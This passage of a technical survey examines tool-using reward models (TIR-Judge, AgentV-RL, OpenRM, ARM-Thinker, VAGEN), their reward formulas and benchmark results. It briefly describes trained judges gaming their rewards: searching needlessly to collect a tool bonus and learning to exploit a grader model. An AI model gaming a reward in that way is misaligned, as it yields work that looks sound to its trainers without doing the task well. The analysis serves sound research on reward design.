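None of these results shows how much of the improvement comes from Python. Reinforcement learning also improves text-only judges, and the 4B model's gain of 11.5 points on broad knowledge is hard to attribute to Python. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off.

The judge with Python was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, so Python improves accuracy beyond what the training alone achieves. The text-only judge was slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench, where Python isn't needed.

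That disadvantage could have several causes. Part of TIR-Judge's training is devoted to writing scripts, while the text-only judge's training is devoted entirely to reasoning in words. The instructions may also differ, since Xu and colleagues' prompt for judging with tools leaves out the request to consider whether an answer is harmless. For a developer who mainly needs to judge conversations or refusals, text-only training looks like the better choice, and it avoids the work of running code safely.

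### AgentV-RL

AgentV-RL (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, April 2026) judges one math solution at a time by checking it forward from the problem and backward from the answer. The backward check can reveal a solution that reads well but leaves out one of the problem's conditions.

The same model learns both checks. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, it samples groups of eight trajectories for a solution, in either direction. The reward is +1 if its verdict of "true" or "false" matches the known correctness of the solution, and −1 otherwise. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 or 0, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread. There is no separate reward for calling Python.

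Choosing among many solutions requires a finer measure than true or false. Zhang, Fu and colleagues therefore use the probability the judge assigns to the word "True", averaged over the forward and backward checks. This worked well in practice for ranking solutions, even though training directly rewards only the verdict and not the probability.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, and different judges chose from the same set. AgentV-RL, built on Qwen3-4B, picked a correct solution for 79.0% of the problems.

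| Judge | Type | Correct choices (%) | AgentV-RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | one score per solution | 53.8 | 25.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | one score per solution | 55.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | one score per step | 70.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think | text-only reasoning | 72.4 | 6.6 |
| AgentV-RL without Python | forward and backward checks | 77.4 | 1.6 |

Zhang, Fu and colleagues emphasize the 25.2-point lead over Skywork-V2, but that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tools. Skywork-V2 is a scalar reward model, so it gives a score without working through the solution, and it comes from a different model family. Qwen3-4B-Think doesn't use tools either, and it beats Skywork-V2 by 18.6 points. Most of the lead therefore comes from using a judge that reasons about the mathematics.

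The comparison with Qwen3-4B-Think is much more useful because the base model is the same. AgentV-RL leads by 6.6 points, or 33 problems out of 500. Without Python, its lead is 5.0 points, so Python adds 1.6 points, or eight problems.

Python's contribution also varies with the number of solutions per problem. On MATH500, it added 0.6 points with 32 solutions and 0.2 with 64. On the Chinese college entrance questions, it added 2.6 points with 32 solutions, 0.5 with 64 and 2.3 with 128. The gain was positive in all six cases and averaged about 1.3 points. It isn't clear whether Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained the version without Python separately or took the interpreter away from a judge that had learned to rely on it. If they took it away, even these small gains could overstate what Python adds.

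The other five points have several possible sources. In tests of each stage, the two-way procedure helped even before training, fine-tuning on demonstrations helped further, and reinforcement learning gave the best results. AgentV-RL also checks each solution twice and writes about three times as much text as the base model. Either check performed well alone, but the two together did best. A fairer test of the procedure would have Qwen3-4B-Think judge each solution repeatedly until it had written as much text as AgentV-RL, then average the results.

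AgentV-RL benefited more than the scalar models from having more solutions to choose from. Going from 32 to 128 solutions raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 73.8% to 79.0%, while Skywork-V2's fell from 54.4% to 53.8%. A larger set contains more correct solutions but also more convincing wrong ones, and a judge benefits from the extra correct solutions only if it can recognize the wrong ones.

The judge's written criticism was also useful for revising solutions. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used it to revise one solution per problem, accuracy on MATH500 reached 84.2% after one round and 89.8% after three. With criticism from Qwen3-4B-Think, the figures were 80.0% and 84.8%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose to 40% after the first round and then fell to 33%, so stopping early may be better on hard problems.

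Python made a bigger difference for TIR-Judge than for AgentV-RL, at least on some tasks, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of this. A language model can check most steps of a written math solution by reasoning in words, and AgentV-RL averaged fewer than two Python calls per solution. Counting letters or working out whether a program passes its test cases is much harder to do that way. A developer deciding whether to train with an interpreter can learn more from a few hundred examples of the intended task than from either judge's average score.

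## Rewarding useful calls and penalizing wasteful ones

A reward for correct verdicts neither encourages nor discourages tool calls that don't affect the verdict, so the number of these calls a trained judge makes depends largely on the starting model's tendency to make them.

Even when a call helps, the signal can be weak. Suppose that searching raises the chance of a correct verdict on some pair from 50% to 60%, and that four of the eight trajectories in a group search and four don't. The four that search will get more verdicts right than the other four in only 48% of such groups, tie in 26%, and do worse in 26%. A judge that searches badly at first may stop searching before it learns to search well.

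Some developers therefore make part of the reward depend on the calls themselves. This is easy to get wrong, because a bonus for calling tools can lead the model to make needless calls, and a penalty can lead it to skip useful ones.

### A bonus for the right search

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRM, a 7B judge trained to compare two long answers to a factual question. OpenRM can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of arXiv papers.

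To get labels without human annotators, they started from documents such as Wikipedia passages and research papers and had a language model write a question about each. The model then answered every question twice, once with the document and once without. They labeled the answer written with the document as the better one. This produced more than 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs on general knowledge, science and medicine. The answers are about twelve times as long as those in TARA, the dataset behind Themis.

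The reward combines the verdict with the choice of tool:

$$R = R_{EM} + \text{sign}(R_{EM})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{tool}$$

R_EM is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so sign(R_EM) equals R_EM. R_tool is 1 if the judge picked the correct tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0 even if the judge picked the correct tool. A correct verdict earns 1.5 with the correct tool and 1 without it.

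The tool term is always 0 or 1, so it can only add to the reward, although Hu and colleagues call it a penalty on irrelevant or excessive calls. It can still act as a penalty because GRPO compares trajectories within a group. Suppose all five trajectories in a group reach the correct verdict, four with the correct tool and one without searching. The first four each get a reward of 1.5 and the last gets 1, so their advantages are +0.5 and −2.0, and training strongly discourages the judge from reaching a correct verdict without a search.

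This makes the definition of a correct tool choice important, and the paper doesn't give one. The closest it comes is the judge's prompt, which recommends arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones. If the labels follow that rule, R_tool rewards the judge for picking the right search engine, whether or not the results helped. It's also unclear whether making no call can count as correct. The paper lists a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for one version of the reward, which would require a tool score of −1 in some cases, so the training code may differ from the formula.

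In one example from the paper, the judge compares two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searches Wikipedia once, finds material on Slavic influences that agrees with answer A, and correctly picks A, mainly because A is more detailed. The formula would give this search the full bonus, even though the judge didn't need it to see which answer was more detailed.

### How much did searching help OpenRM?

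The table shows accuracy on test pairs that Hu and colleagues built the same way as the training pairs. The prompted judges with search followed a fixed fact-checking procedure.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, text only | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with search | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
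| GPT-4o with search | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, text only | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with search | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| RM-R1, text only | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| RM-R1 trained on OpenRM's data | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenRM | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

The most useful comparison is between OpenRM, which scores 91.33, and RM-R1, a text-only judge of the same size trained on the same data, which scores 68.00. But the two also differ in training method, and Hu and colleagues attribute RM-R1's lower score to this, so the 23-point gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone. Retraining OpenRM without search would be a fairer test.

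The scores on medicine suggest a problem with the labels. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on only 33% of those pairs, far below chance, which means it usually preferred the answer written without the document. A judge that reversed its verdicts would score 67%. The two kinds of answer must therefore differ in some way visible in the text, and a judge can learn to recognize that difference without searching. In one pair that the paper prints in full, an answer opens with a remark that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic.

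The search tools also suit this test unusually well. Many of the questions come from Wikipedia passages and research papers, which are also what the judge searches, so it can sometimes find the document behind the better answer. A judge would rarely find such a document when evaluating ordinary answers. OpenRM did perform reasonably well on two outside benchmarks.

### What happened when the bonus changed

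Hu and colleagues also trained OpenRM with three other versions of the reward. With the verdict reward alone, the judge wrote shorter responses, mostly stopped searching and became noticeably less accurate. They call this lazy searching. So a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can fail to learn to use a tool, even one that suits the data well.

In another version, the judge earned the tool bonus even if its verdict was wrong, and it then searched too much in both training and testing. A judge that can't tell which answer is better can still collect 0.5 for a suitable search, so it has a reason to search even when searching won't help it decide. Requiring a correct verdict removes that incentive, although it doesn't ensure that the search contributed to the verdict.

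The last version doubled λ to 1, and accuracy fell from 89.60 to 86.90. (The ablation's 89.60 for the standard judge is slightly below the 91.33 in the main results.) Hu and colleagues found no significant difference and conclude that the weight matters little. However, with 2,000 test pairs, the 2.7-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so the larger bonus may well have reduced accuracy.

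### A discount for faulty calls

Xu and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with TIR-Judge. They pay no bonus for calling Python, but sharply reduce the reward for a correct verdict if the judge used it badly:

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1]\big)$$

R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_t is 1 if every script ran without an error and the judge made at most three calls. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format, but on safety and general helpfulness prompts, R_f is 1 only if the output follows the format and the judge made no calls. The expression in square brackets is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so a trajectory can earn only 1, 0.1 or 0.

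A group of eight trajectories might contain four that are correct and clean, two that are correct but contain a failed script, and two that are wrong. Their rewards would have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.476.

| Trajectory | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the verdict counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no faults | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Correct, one failed script | 2 | 0.1 | −0.89 | +0.58 |
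| Wrong | 2 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.73 |

Training penalizes a correct verdict with one failed script almost as heavily as a wrong verdict, even when the judge read the error message, fixed the script and got the right answer from it. This should teach judges to write working code the first time, but it gives them little incentive to learn to repair mistakes. Raising the reward for such trajectories from 0.1 to 0.5 would change their advantage to −0.30, a much milder penalty.

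The 0.1 reward has a different effect on hard pairs. If seven trajectories are wrong and the eighth is correct but has a failed script, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. A reward of 1 would give it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. A correct trajectory with a failed script therefore gets full credit when the rest of its group is wrong, but a negative advantage when several others are correct without failed scripts.

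The comparison below shows the rewards under each rule. In OpenRM, an unsuitable call is one that uses the wrong search engine, and in TIR-Judge it is a script that fails or is forbidden.

| Trajectory | Verdict only | OpenRM | OpenRM with a bonus for any verdict | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, suitable call | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, unsuitable call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
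| Wrong, suitable call | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, no call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TIR-Judge gives a correct verdict the same reward whether the judge ran no scripts or three that run without errors. Needless calls within the cap of three carry no penalty, except on the two types of prompt where the rule forbids them. There is also no bonus for calling Python, so the judge has to learn that scripts are useful through their effect on its verdicts.

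The filter on training groups weakens the rule further, because Xu and colleagues describe it as based on verdicts rather than the full reward. It would therefore often remove easy pairs, where a call is most likely to be needless, before the discount could have any effect. For example, if a judge gets all eight verdicts right on a safety prompt and runs Python in four of them, the filter would remove the group even though the rewards differ.

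Something else must also limit TIR-Judge-Zero's tool use. It runs faster than the text-only judges Xu and colleagues compared it with, which they attribute to favoring short trajectories with few calls during fine-tuning. They don't report training without the call cap or the ban, so the contribution of each is unknown.

A more direct way to discourage needless calls is to subtract a small penalty for each one. A judge would then benefit from a call only if it raised the chance of a correct verdict by more than the penalty. But GRPO can make the size of the penalty irrelevant, because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. If all eight verdicts are right and half the trajectories made one call with a penalty of 0.05, the advantages are +1 for the trajectories without a call and −1 for those with one. A penalty of 0.0005 would give the same result. In groups like this, the judge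 learns to avoid the tool as strongly as it would learn to avoid a wrong verdict. Developers can prevent this by leaving out the division by the spread, or by using the filter that drops these groups.

### Measuring whether a call helps

None of these rules checks whether a call improved the verdict. Doing so requires running the same judge on the same pair with and without the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, offer useful definitions. A model needs a tool on a question if it can't answer well enough without one. The utility of the tool is the model's score when it has to use the tool minus its score when it can't. For a judge, the score would be the probability of a correct verdict:

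$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{tool}}(x) - p_{\text{no tool}}(x)$$

In the invented group of eight trajectories for the letter-counting pair, four of the five that used a script were correct, compared with one of the three that didn't. The estimated utility is therefore 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A needless call is one made when Δ is zero or negative, and a skipped call is one not made when Δ is positive.

A judge's need for help limits a tool's utility, since a judge that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points of accuracy. But a tool may have no utility even when the need is great. For example, a judge may do no better than chance at predicting which of two condolence notes people prefer, and Python can't help with that.

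Wu and colleagues measured both quantities for seven models on six tasks with web search or a calculator. One task asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. The table shows factuality scores from 0 to 1 and, in parentheses, the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
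|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding when to search. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that had room for improvement and worsened 32% of those that were already good.

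The last column probably overstates what a perfect tool policy could achieve. It takes the better of two attempts on every question, and some attempts are better only by luck. Choosing the better attempt would raise the score even if neither used search. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues could run only with random sampling.

A reliable tool can also lower accuracy. On word problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator 97% of the time and solved 2%. When Wu and colleagues allowed the calculator on only the first 20% of problems, the model solved 14%. The calculator's results were exact, but the model often failed to use them properly.

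*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting is a poor way to reduce tool calls. Across six models, an instruction to use tools sparingly because they are expensive cut 0.46 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed.

Sun and colleagues got better results by training a simple linear classifier on a model's internal state after it read the task but before it wrote anything. The labels recorded whether the model failed the task without tools. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They then used its prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 0.48 per task and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Fine-tuning the whole model on up to 6,000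 examples didn't consistently reduce calls.

The same classifier might work for a judge, but because it predicts need rather than utility, it would favor calling Python for the condolence notes even though Python wouldn't help. Predicting utility is harder because utility also depends on what the tool will return. When Wu and colleagues tried to predict utility from a model's internal state, they got little improvement over the model's own decisions.

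A tool can change a model's behavior even when the model never calls it, which also complicates comparisons between runs with and without the tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models 500 easy questions, each paired with a tool that covered a related topic but couldn't answer the question. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. Without a tool, for example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected.

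If a judge reacts this way, penalizing calls won't help, since the judge isn't making any. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, so a better prompt is worth trying first. A developer measuring utility should also include runs where the judge has the tool but doesn't use it.

Utility can also be measured for each call in a trajectory. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal utility of a call as the change in the probability of success from just before it to just after. They had GPT-5.4 read each trajectory and mark every call as useful or not, rather than estimating those probabilities from repeated runs. They then removed tools from two agents working on 25 software tasks. With all their tools, the agents solved 8 and 9 tasks. Without the chat and ticket tools, whose calls GPT-5.4 had mostly marked as useless, they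 solved 9 each. Without the log-reading tool as well, they solved 6 and 5. The results fit the labels, but they rest on a few tasks.

All four studies tested models that answer questions or carry out tasks, not judges. Measuring utility is harder for a judge because it can guess. If a judge picks at random with and without a tool, the tool will appear to correct the verdict in a quarter of single comparisons and spoil it in another quarter. Eight runs with the tool and eight without leave a standard error of up to 0.25 in Δ, and reducing it to 0.05 can take 200 runs each way. Averaging over many similar pairs, such as all those with a word limit, is more practical than labeling each pair separately.

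### Giving credit to single calls

GRPO gives a pointless call the same credit as a useful one in the same trajectory. Two methods from 2026 avoid this by scoring each call separately. Both were designed for models that answer questions, but a judge could use either with some changes.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, reward a search if its results make the correct answer more probable. After each search, they compute the probability that the model would give to the correct answer. They then replace the retrieved documents with documents from unrelated questions and compute it again. The difference in log-probability is the information gain:

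$$IG_t = \log p(a^* \mid \text{real results}_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(a^* \mid \text{random results}_{t,j})$$

Here a* is the correct answer, t is the search step, and N is 3. The log-probabilities are averages per token, so that long answers don't count more than short ones.

One question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, and the correct answer is Maximilian Wundt. The answer's log-probability per token was −1.82 with the real search results and −3.54 with random ones. The gain of 1.72 means that each token of the answer was, on average, about 5.6 times as likely with the real results as with the random ones.

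Liang and colleagues multiply this gain by 0.3, divide the result evenly among the search query's tokens, and add it to the advantages of those tokens only. A ten-token query with a gain of 1.72 gets an extra 0.05 per token. Without the division, the model learned to write needlessly long queries because each extra token received another bonus. The bonus also provides a training signal when every trajectory in the group fails, whereas ordinary GRPO provides none.

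A good search can have a negative gain. A search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed had a gain of −0.24, although the query was sound and the results contained the answer. The model could already give the year, and the other dates in the results slightly lowered its confidence. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore any gain between −0.5 and 0.5, and multiply gains below −0.5 by 0.1.

With full penalties, the model learned to avoid searching. Its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 39.1%, lower than the 40.3% it reached without information gain in the reward. With the complete method, accuracy was 43.0% and the model searched more selectively. It averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on those that need several, while a comparable model trained without the method averaged 2.0 and 2.3. The extra computation added about 6.4% to training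 time.

For a judge, a* would be the letter of the better answer, which the preference label already provides, but the thresholds would need to change. A judge choosing between two answers often starts with a probability near 50% for the correct letter, where even complete certainty would be a gain of only 0.69. A script that raises this probability from 60% to 95% gains 0.46, so the original threshold would discard it.

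Random results are also a problem for Python calls because the output of someone else's script may look exactly like the real output, whereas an article about an unrelated subject is easy to ignore. If "A: 58, B: 60" replaces the real letter counts, the judge will probably treat it as correct. A blank or clearly irrelevant output might be a better baseline. The judge also usually reasons about a result before deciding, so the probabilities of A and B immediately after the call may not reflect its final verdict.

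In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a second model to grade the calls. In their example, the first model must identify a man's paternal grandfather. It sensibly searches for the man's father and finds him, but then gives the father as the final answer. A reward based only on the final answer would penalize the useful search as well as the mistake.

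To create training data, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 read complete trajectories and give every call two scores of 0 or 1, one for necessity (whether the call made real progress) and one for quality (whether its input was sensible). The call's label is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if both scores are 1. The team trained the grader on 10,000 labeled trajectories and found that models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters worked better than one with 7 billion, perhaps because the larger one overfitted.

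During reinforcement learning, the grader's score is added as a small reward at the end of each call. Ma and colleagues at first compared all the calls in a group with each other, and the model learned to avoid low scores by making fewer calls. They fixed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. This probably helped because later calls tend to add less, so pooling all the calls would make a reasonable follow-up search look bad next to an opening one. In Liang and colleagues' training, the second search brought less information than the first, and the third brought less still.

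The grader improved results modestly. With GRPO, it raised a 7B model's average on seven question-answering benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.6%, and that of its math counterpart, which writes Python, from 52.2% to 53.7% on five math benchmarks. Scoring both the quality and the necessity of calls worked better than scoring either alone. The model made too many calls and did worst when only quality was scored. Scoring only necessity reduced the number of calls, but Ma and colleagues suspect that those calls were less well made.

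Adapting this method to a judge would mostly require new labels. Giving the labeling model the preference label along with the trajectory would help it identify scripts that ran cleanly but supported the wrong answer. It would still only be estimating whether a call was necessary. A developer could check a sample of these estimates by removing the call's output and having the judge continue several times from that point. The grader also adds another model that has to run during training and that the judge can learn to exploit.

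For some judging tasks, a simpler solution is to check the evidence with a program, as Deng and colleagues did with the inputs that ARBITER supplied to break faulty code. This might also work for instructions such as word limits and required letters. Xu and colleagues already used checking programs to label many of those pairs, so a developer could compare the output of the judge's script with that of the original checker. A script that counts letters but ignores capitals would then earn no credit, even if the judge guessed the right answer.

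## Judges that inspect images, documents and software

A tool that enlarges part of a photo or opens a settings menu returns an image that the judge still has to interpret, whereas a script that counts letters prints a number that needs little interpretation. Mistakes in the call are also harder to notice, because a crop of the wrong corner is still a valid image. In live software, the judge often has to click to inspect something, and the click can change what it is inspecting.

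Three systems from 2025 and 2026 judge work by inspecting images, documents or software, and they differ in how much of their tool policy is learned. ARM-Thinker inspects images and document pages and learns the whole policy. VAGEN checks the work of computer-use agents by following a prompt and learns none of the policy. VeriCUA also checks these agents' work, but it uses a trained judge to decide what to check and when to stop, while an untrained model operates the interface.

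### Cropping images and fetching pages

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, to judge answers about pictures and documents. In one example, the question is which animals appear in four yellow patterns on a dark red box. One answer confidently identifies them as fish, the other as crabs. The box is a small detail in a large photo, so a judge that sees only the whole photo may have to guess.

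ARM-Thinker can crop an image by giving the corners of a rectangle, with coordinates from 0 to 1000. The tool returns that part of the image, enlarged if it is very small. For a long document, ARM-Thinker starts with all the pages tiled into one image. It can then request a page by number, or describe what it is looking for and get up to five pages side by side. It also has 19 small programs that check text for properties such as word count and required keywords.

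Ding and colleagues first trained the judge on demonstrations. To make them, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write flawed answers to questions with known answers, then had stronger models use the tools to judge the resulting pairs. The researchers kept trajectories with a valid format, a correct verdict and a successful tool call. According to the supplement to *ARM-Thinker*, this stage used about 6,000 examples built around the tools and 40,000 ordinary preference examples. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 20,000 image items and 4,000 document items.

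The paper's first training stage is meant to teach the model tool calls by example, so reinforcement learning probably refined behavior the model already had. This doesn't fit the paper's description of tool use as learned from rewards without demonstrations.

### Rewarding the call and the verdict together

The reinforcement learning has two stages. In the first, the judge earns a reward for the correct format and another for making any tool call, whatever its verdict. The second stage brings in accuracy:

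$$R = \begin{cases} R_f + R_{try} & \text{wrong verdict, at least one call} \\ R_f + R_a & \text{correct verdict, no successful call} \\ R_f + R_a + R_{succ} & \text{correct verdict, at least one successful call} \end{cases}$$

R_f is the format reward, R_try rewards an attempt to use a tool, R_a rewards a correct verdict, and R_succ is a bonus for a correct verdict with a working call. A wrong verdict without a call presumably earns only R_f.

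Here is a made-up group of eight trajectories, with R_try = 0.2, R_a = 1 and R_succ = 0.5. The format reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels out.

| Trajectory | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, successful crop | 3 | 1.5 | +1.06 |
| Correct, no crop | 2 | 1.0 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, with a crop | 2 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| Wrong, no crop | 1 | 0 | −1.44 |

Accuracy affects the reward most, and a successful crop raises the reward whether the verdict is right or wrong. Ding and colleagues describe R_succ as credit for calls that contribute to a correct verdict, but the formula only requires that some call succeeded. When every verdict in a group is correct, the trajectories' rewards differ only by this bonus, so training on easy items pushes the judge toward needless calls. The team removed items that the base model judged correctly in all five attempts, which helps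 at the start of training but not with items that become easy later.

Ding and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. With rewards for accuracy and format alone, the judge averaged about 0.7 calls per item and finished at 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for calling a tool raised this to 1.15 calls and 78.5%. The full reward did best, with about 1.12 calls. They conclude that the fixed bonus causes overuse and their own reward corrects it, but 1.15 and 1.12 are nearly the same. Their results show more convincingly that the judge called tools too rarely when rewarded only for accuracy and format, as OpenRM did when rewarded only for its verdict.

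### ARMBench-VL

To test judges on tasks that need tools, Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL, which has 1,499 items in three parts. The 550 items on fine detail resemble the fish and crabs example. Another 460 are questions about long documents, such as which marketing channel led to the most conversions, which is answered on page 16. In the remaining 489, the judge decides whether a single response meets a constraint, such as a story having 120 to 150 words. For the first two parts, a much larger Qwen model wrote the right and wrong answers in matching style and length, so that these wouldn't reveal which answer was right.

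| Model | Fine detail | Long documents | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 51.8 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 47.6 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 58.7 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 67.6 | 52.4 | 73.8 | 64.6 |

The largest gain over the base model, 28 points, is on instructions, where the tools perform computations and don't inspect anything. The reinforcement learning data didn't include that task. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill generalizes, although the demonstrations included about 1,000 examples of the task.

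The document score of 52.4% on 460 items is not clearly better than guessing, which should score about 50% because each item has two possible verdicts. The search tool may be partly responsible. It ranks pages with an older version of CLIP, a model that matches text to pictures and shrinks each picture to 224 pixels a side. Ordinary print is unreadable at that size. If the tool fetches the wrong pages, a better policy for using it can't help much.

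The most useful experiment tested the model with and without its tools. V* is a set of questions about small details in large photos. The model answers these questions itself instead of judging someone else's answers.

| Model | ARMBench-VL, no tools | ARMBench-VL, tools | V*, no tools | V*, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1 | 44.3 | 75.4 | 50.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2 | 64.6 | 82.2 | 86.4 |

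Access to tools lowered the untrained model's score on V* by 25 points, much as Python had hurt the untrained Qwen3-8B on IFBench. After training, the same tools helped on both tests, which is good evidence that the model learned to use them. But ARM-Thinker gained 18.5 points on ARMBench-VL, and 13.1 of those remain when it has no tools. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to judge. Some of it may have come simply from learning to return a usable verdict, since the base model scored below chance on two of the benchmark's three parts.

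ARM-Thinker scored 67.8% on VL-RewardBench, which covers answers about images. Its base model scored 50.1% and GPT-4o scored 65.8%. Ding and colleagues presented the work at the CVPR conference in 2026, when GPT-4o was already a weak point of comparison.

### VAGEN reads the record first

A photo doesn't change and contains everything the judge needs, but a computer-use agent's work is harder to check because its screenshots may not show the result. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built VAGEN to judge this kind of work. Their paper has the same main title, *Agentic Reward Modeling*, as the RewardAgent paper. VAGEN is a prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, with four tools. It can open the screenshot from any step of the agent's record, run shell commands, run Python, and use the mouse and keyboard in the software the agent left open. On Android phones, it can only view screenshots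 and interact with the software directly.

Before VAGEN starts, another language model condenses the record to one sentence per step. It keeps what was on the screen and what the agent did, and drops the agent's plans and opinions, which are often wrong when the agent is weak. The prompt then sets out an order of checks:

1. Judge from the summary and the last screenshot, without any tools.
2. If that isn't enough, open screenshots from the steps that matter.
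3. If the record still doesn't settle it, inspect the live software, trying shell commands and Python before the mouse and keyboard.

VAGEN can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. The order of its steps is fixed by hand, but the model decides when to move on, which screenshots to open and what to run.

In one case, a user asked an agent to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, the panel closed, and the agent reported success. VAGEN checked the screenshots, which showed the switch off and then a bare desktop. It then inspected the live desktop, where a notification was still showing, and found the panel with the switch still off. VAGEN confirmed this with shell commands and marked the attempt as a failure.

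Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with earlier judges on attempts at 361 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. All the judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged one set of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself and another by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. Each cell shows accuracy against the benchmark's own test scripts, then against labels corrected by people.

| Judge | Evidence | Claude's attempts | UI-TARS's attempts |
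|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | last screenshot | 70.2 / 73.8 | 72.9 / 79.8 |
| ZeroGUI | last 15 screenshots | 77.2 / 83.7 | 78.9 / 86.7 |
| FullTrajEval | last 15 screenshots, all actions | 78.1 / 84.7 | 77.8 / 85.3 |
| ProRe | mainly the live software | 80.2 / 87.3 | 81.2 / 88.4 |
| VAGEN | record, then live software | 83.1 / 92.9 | 85.0 / 93.4 |

The labels needed correcting because the scripts reject some valid solutions. One script accepted a photo named "Mount Hua.jpg" but not "Mount Huashan.jpg". Two reviewers checked Claude's rejected attempts and agreed that 34 had succeeded. VAGEN's accuracy rose by almost ten points with the new labels, so it must have accepted practically all of those 34. On Claude's attempts, it beat the best judge that only reads the record by 8.2 points with the corrected labels and 5.0 with the original ones.

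Access to the live software explains this lead. Without the three live tools, VAGEN scored 78.5 against the scripts, about the same as FullTrajEval, so choosing its own screenshots reduced the number of images it used but did not make it more accurate. Removing mouse and keyboard access lowered the score by 3.7 points, more than removing both the shell and Python, which lowered it by 1.1. Letting the model plan its own checks instead of following the prescribed order lowered the score by 2.3 points.

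VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps per attempt, compared with 6.4 when it could only read the record, so it probably used the live software quite often. It also needs a strong model. When Wang and colleagues ran VAGEN on Qwen3-VL-4B, its accuracy on desktop tasks was 65.3%, lower than the 71.5% of ZeroGUI on the same model. A small model given the same tools and instructions evidently could not use them well.

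### One attempt per state

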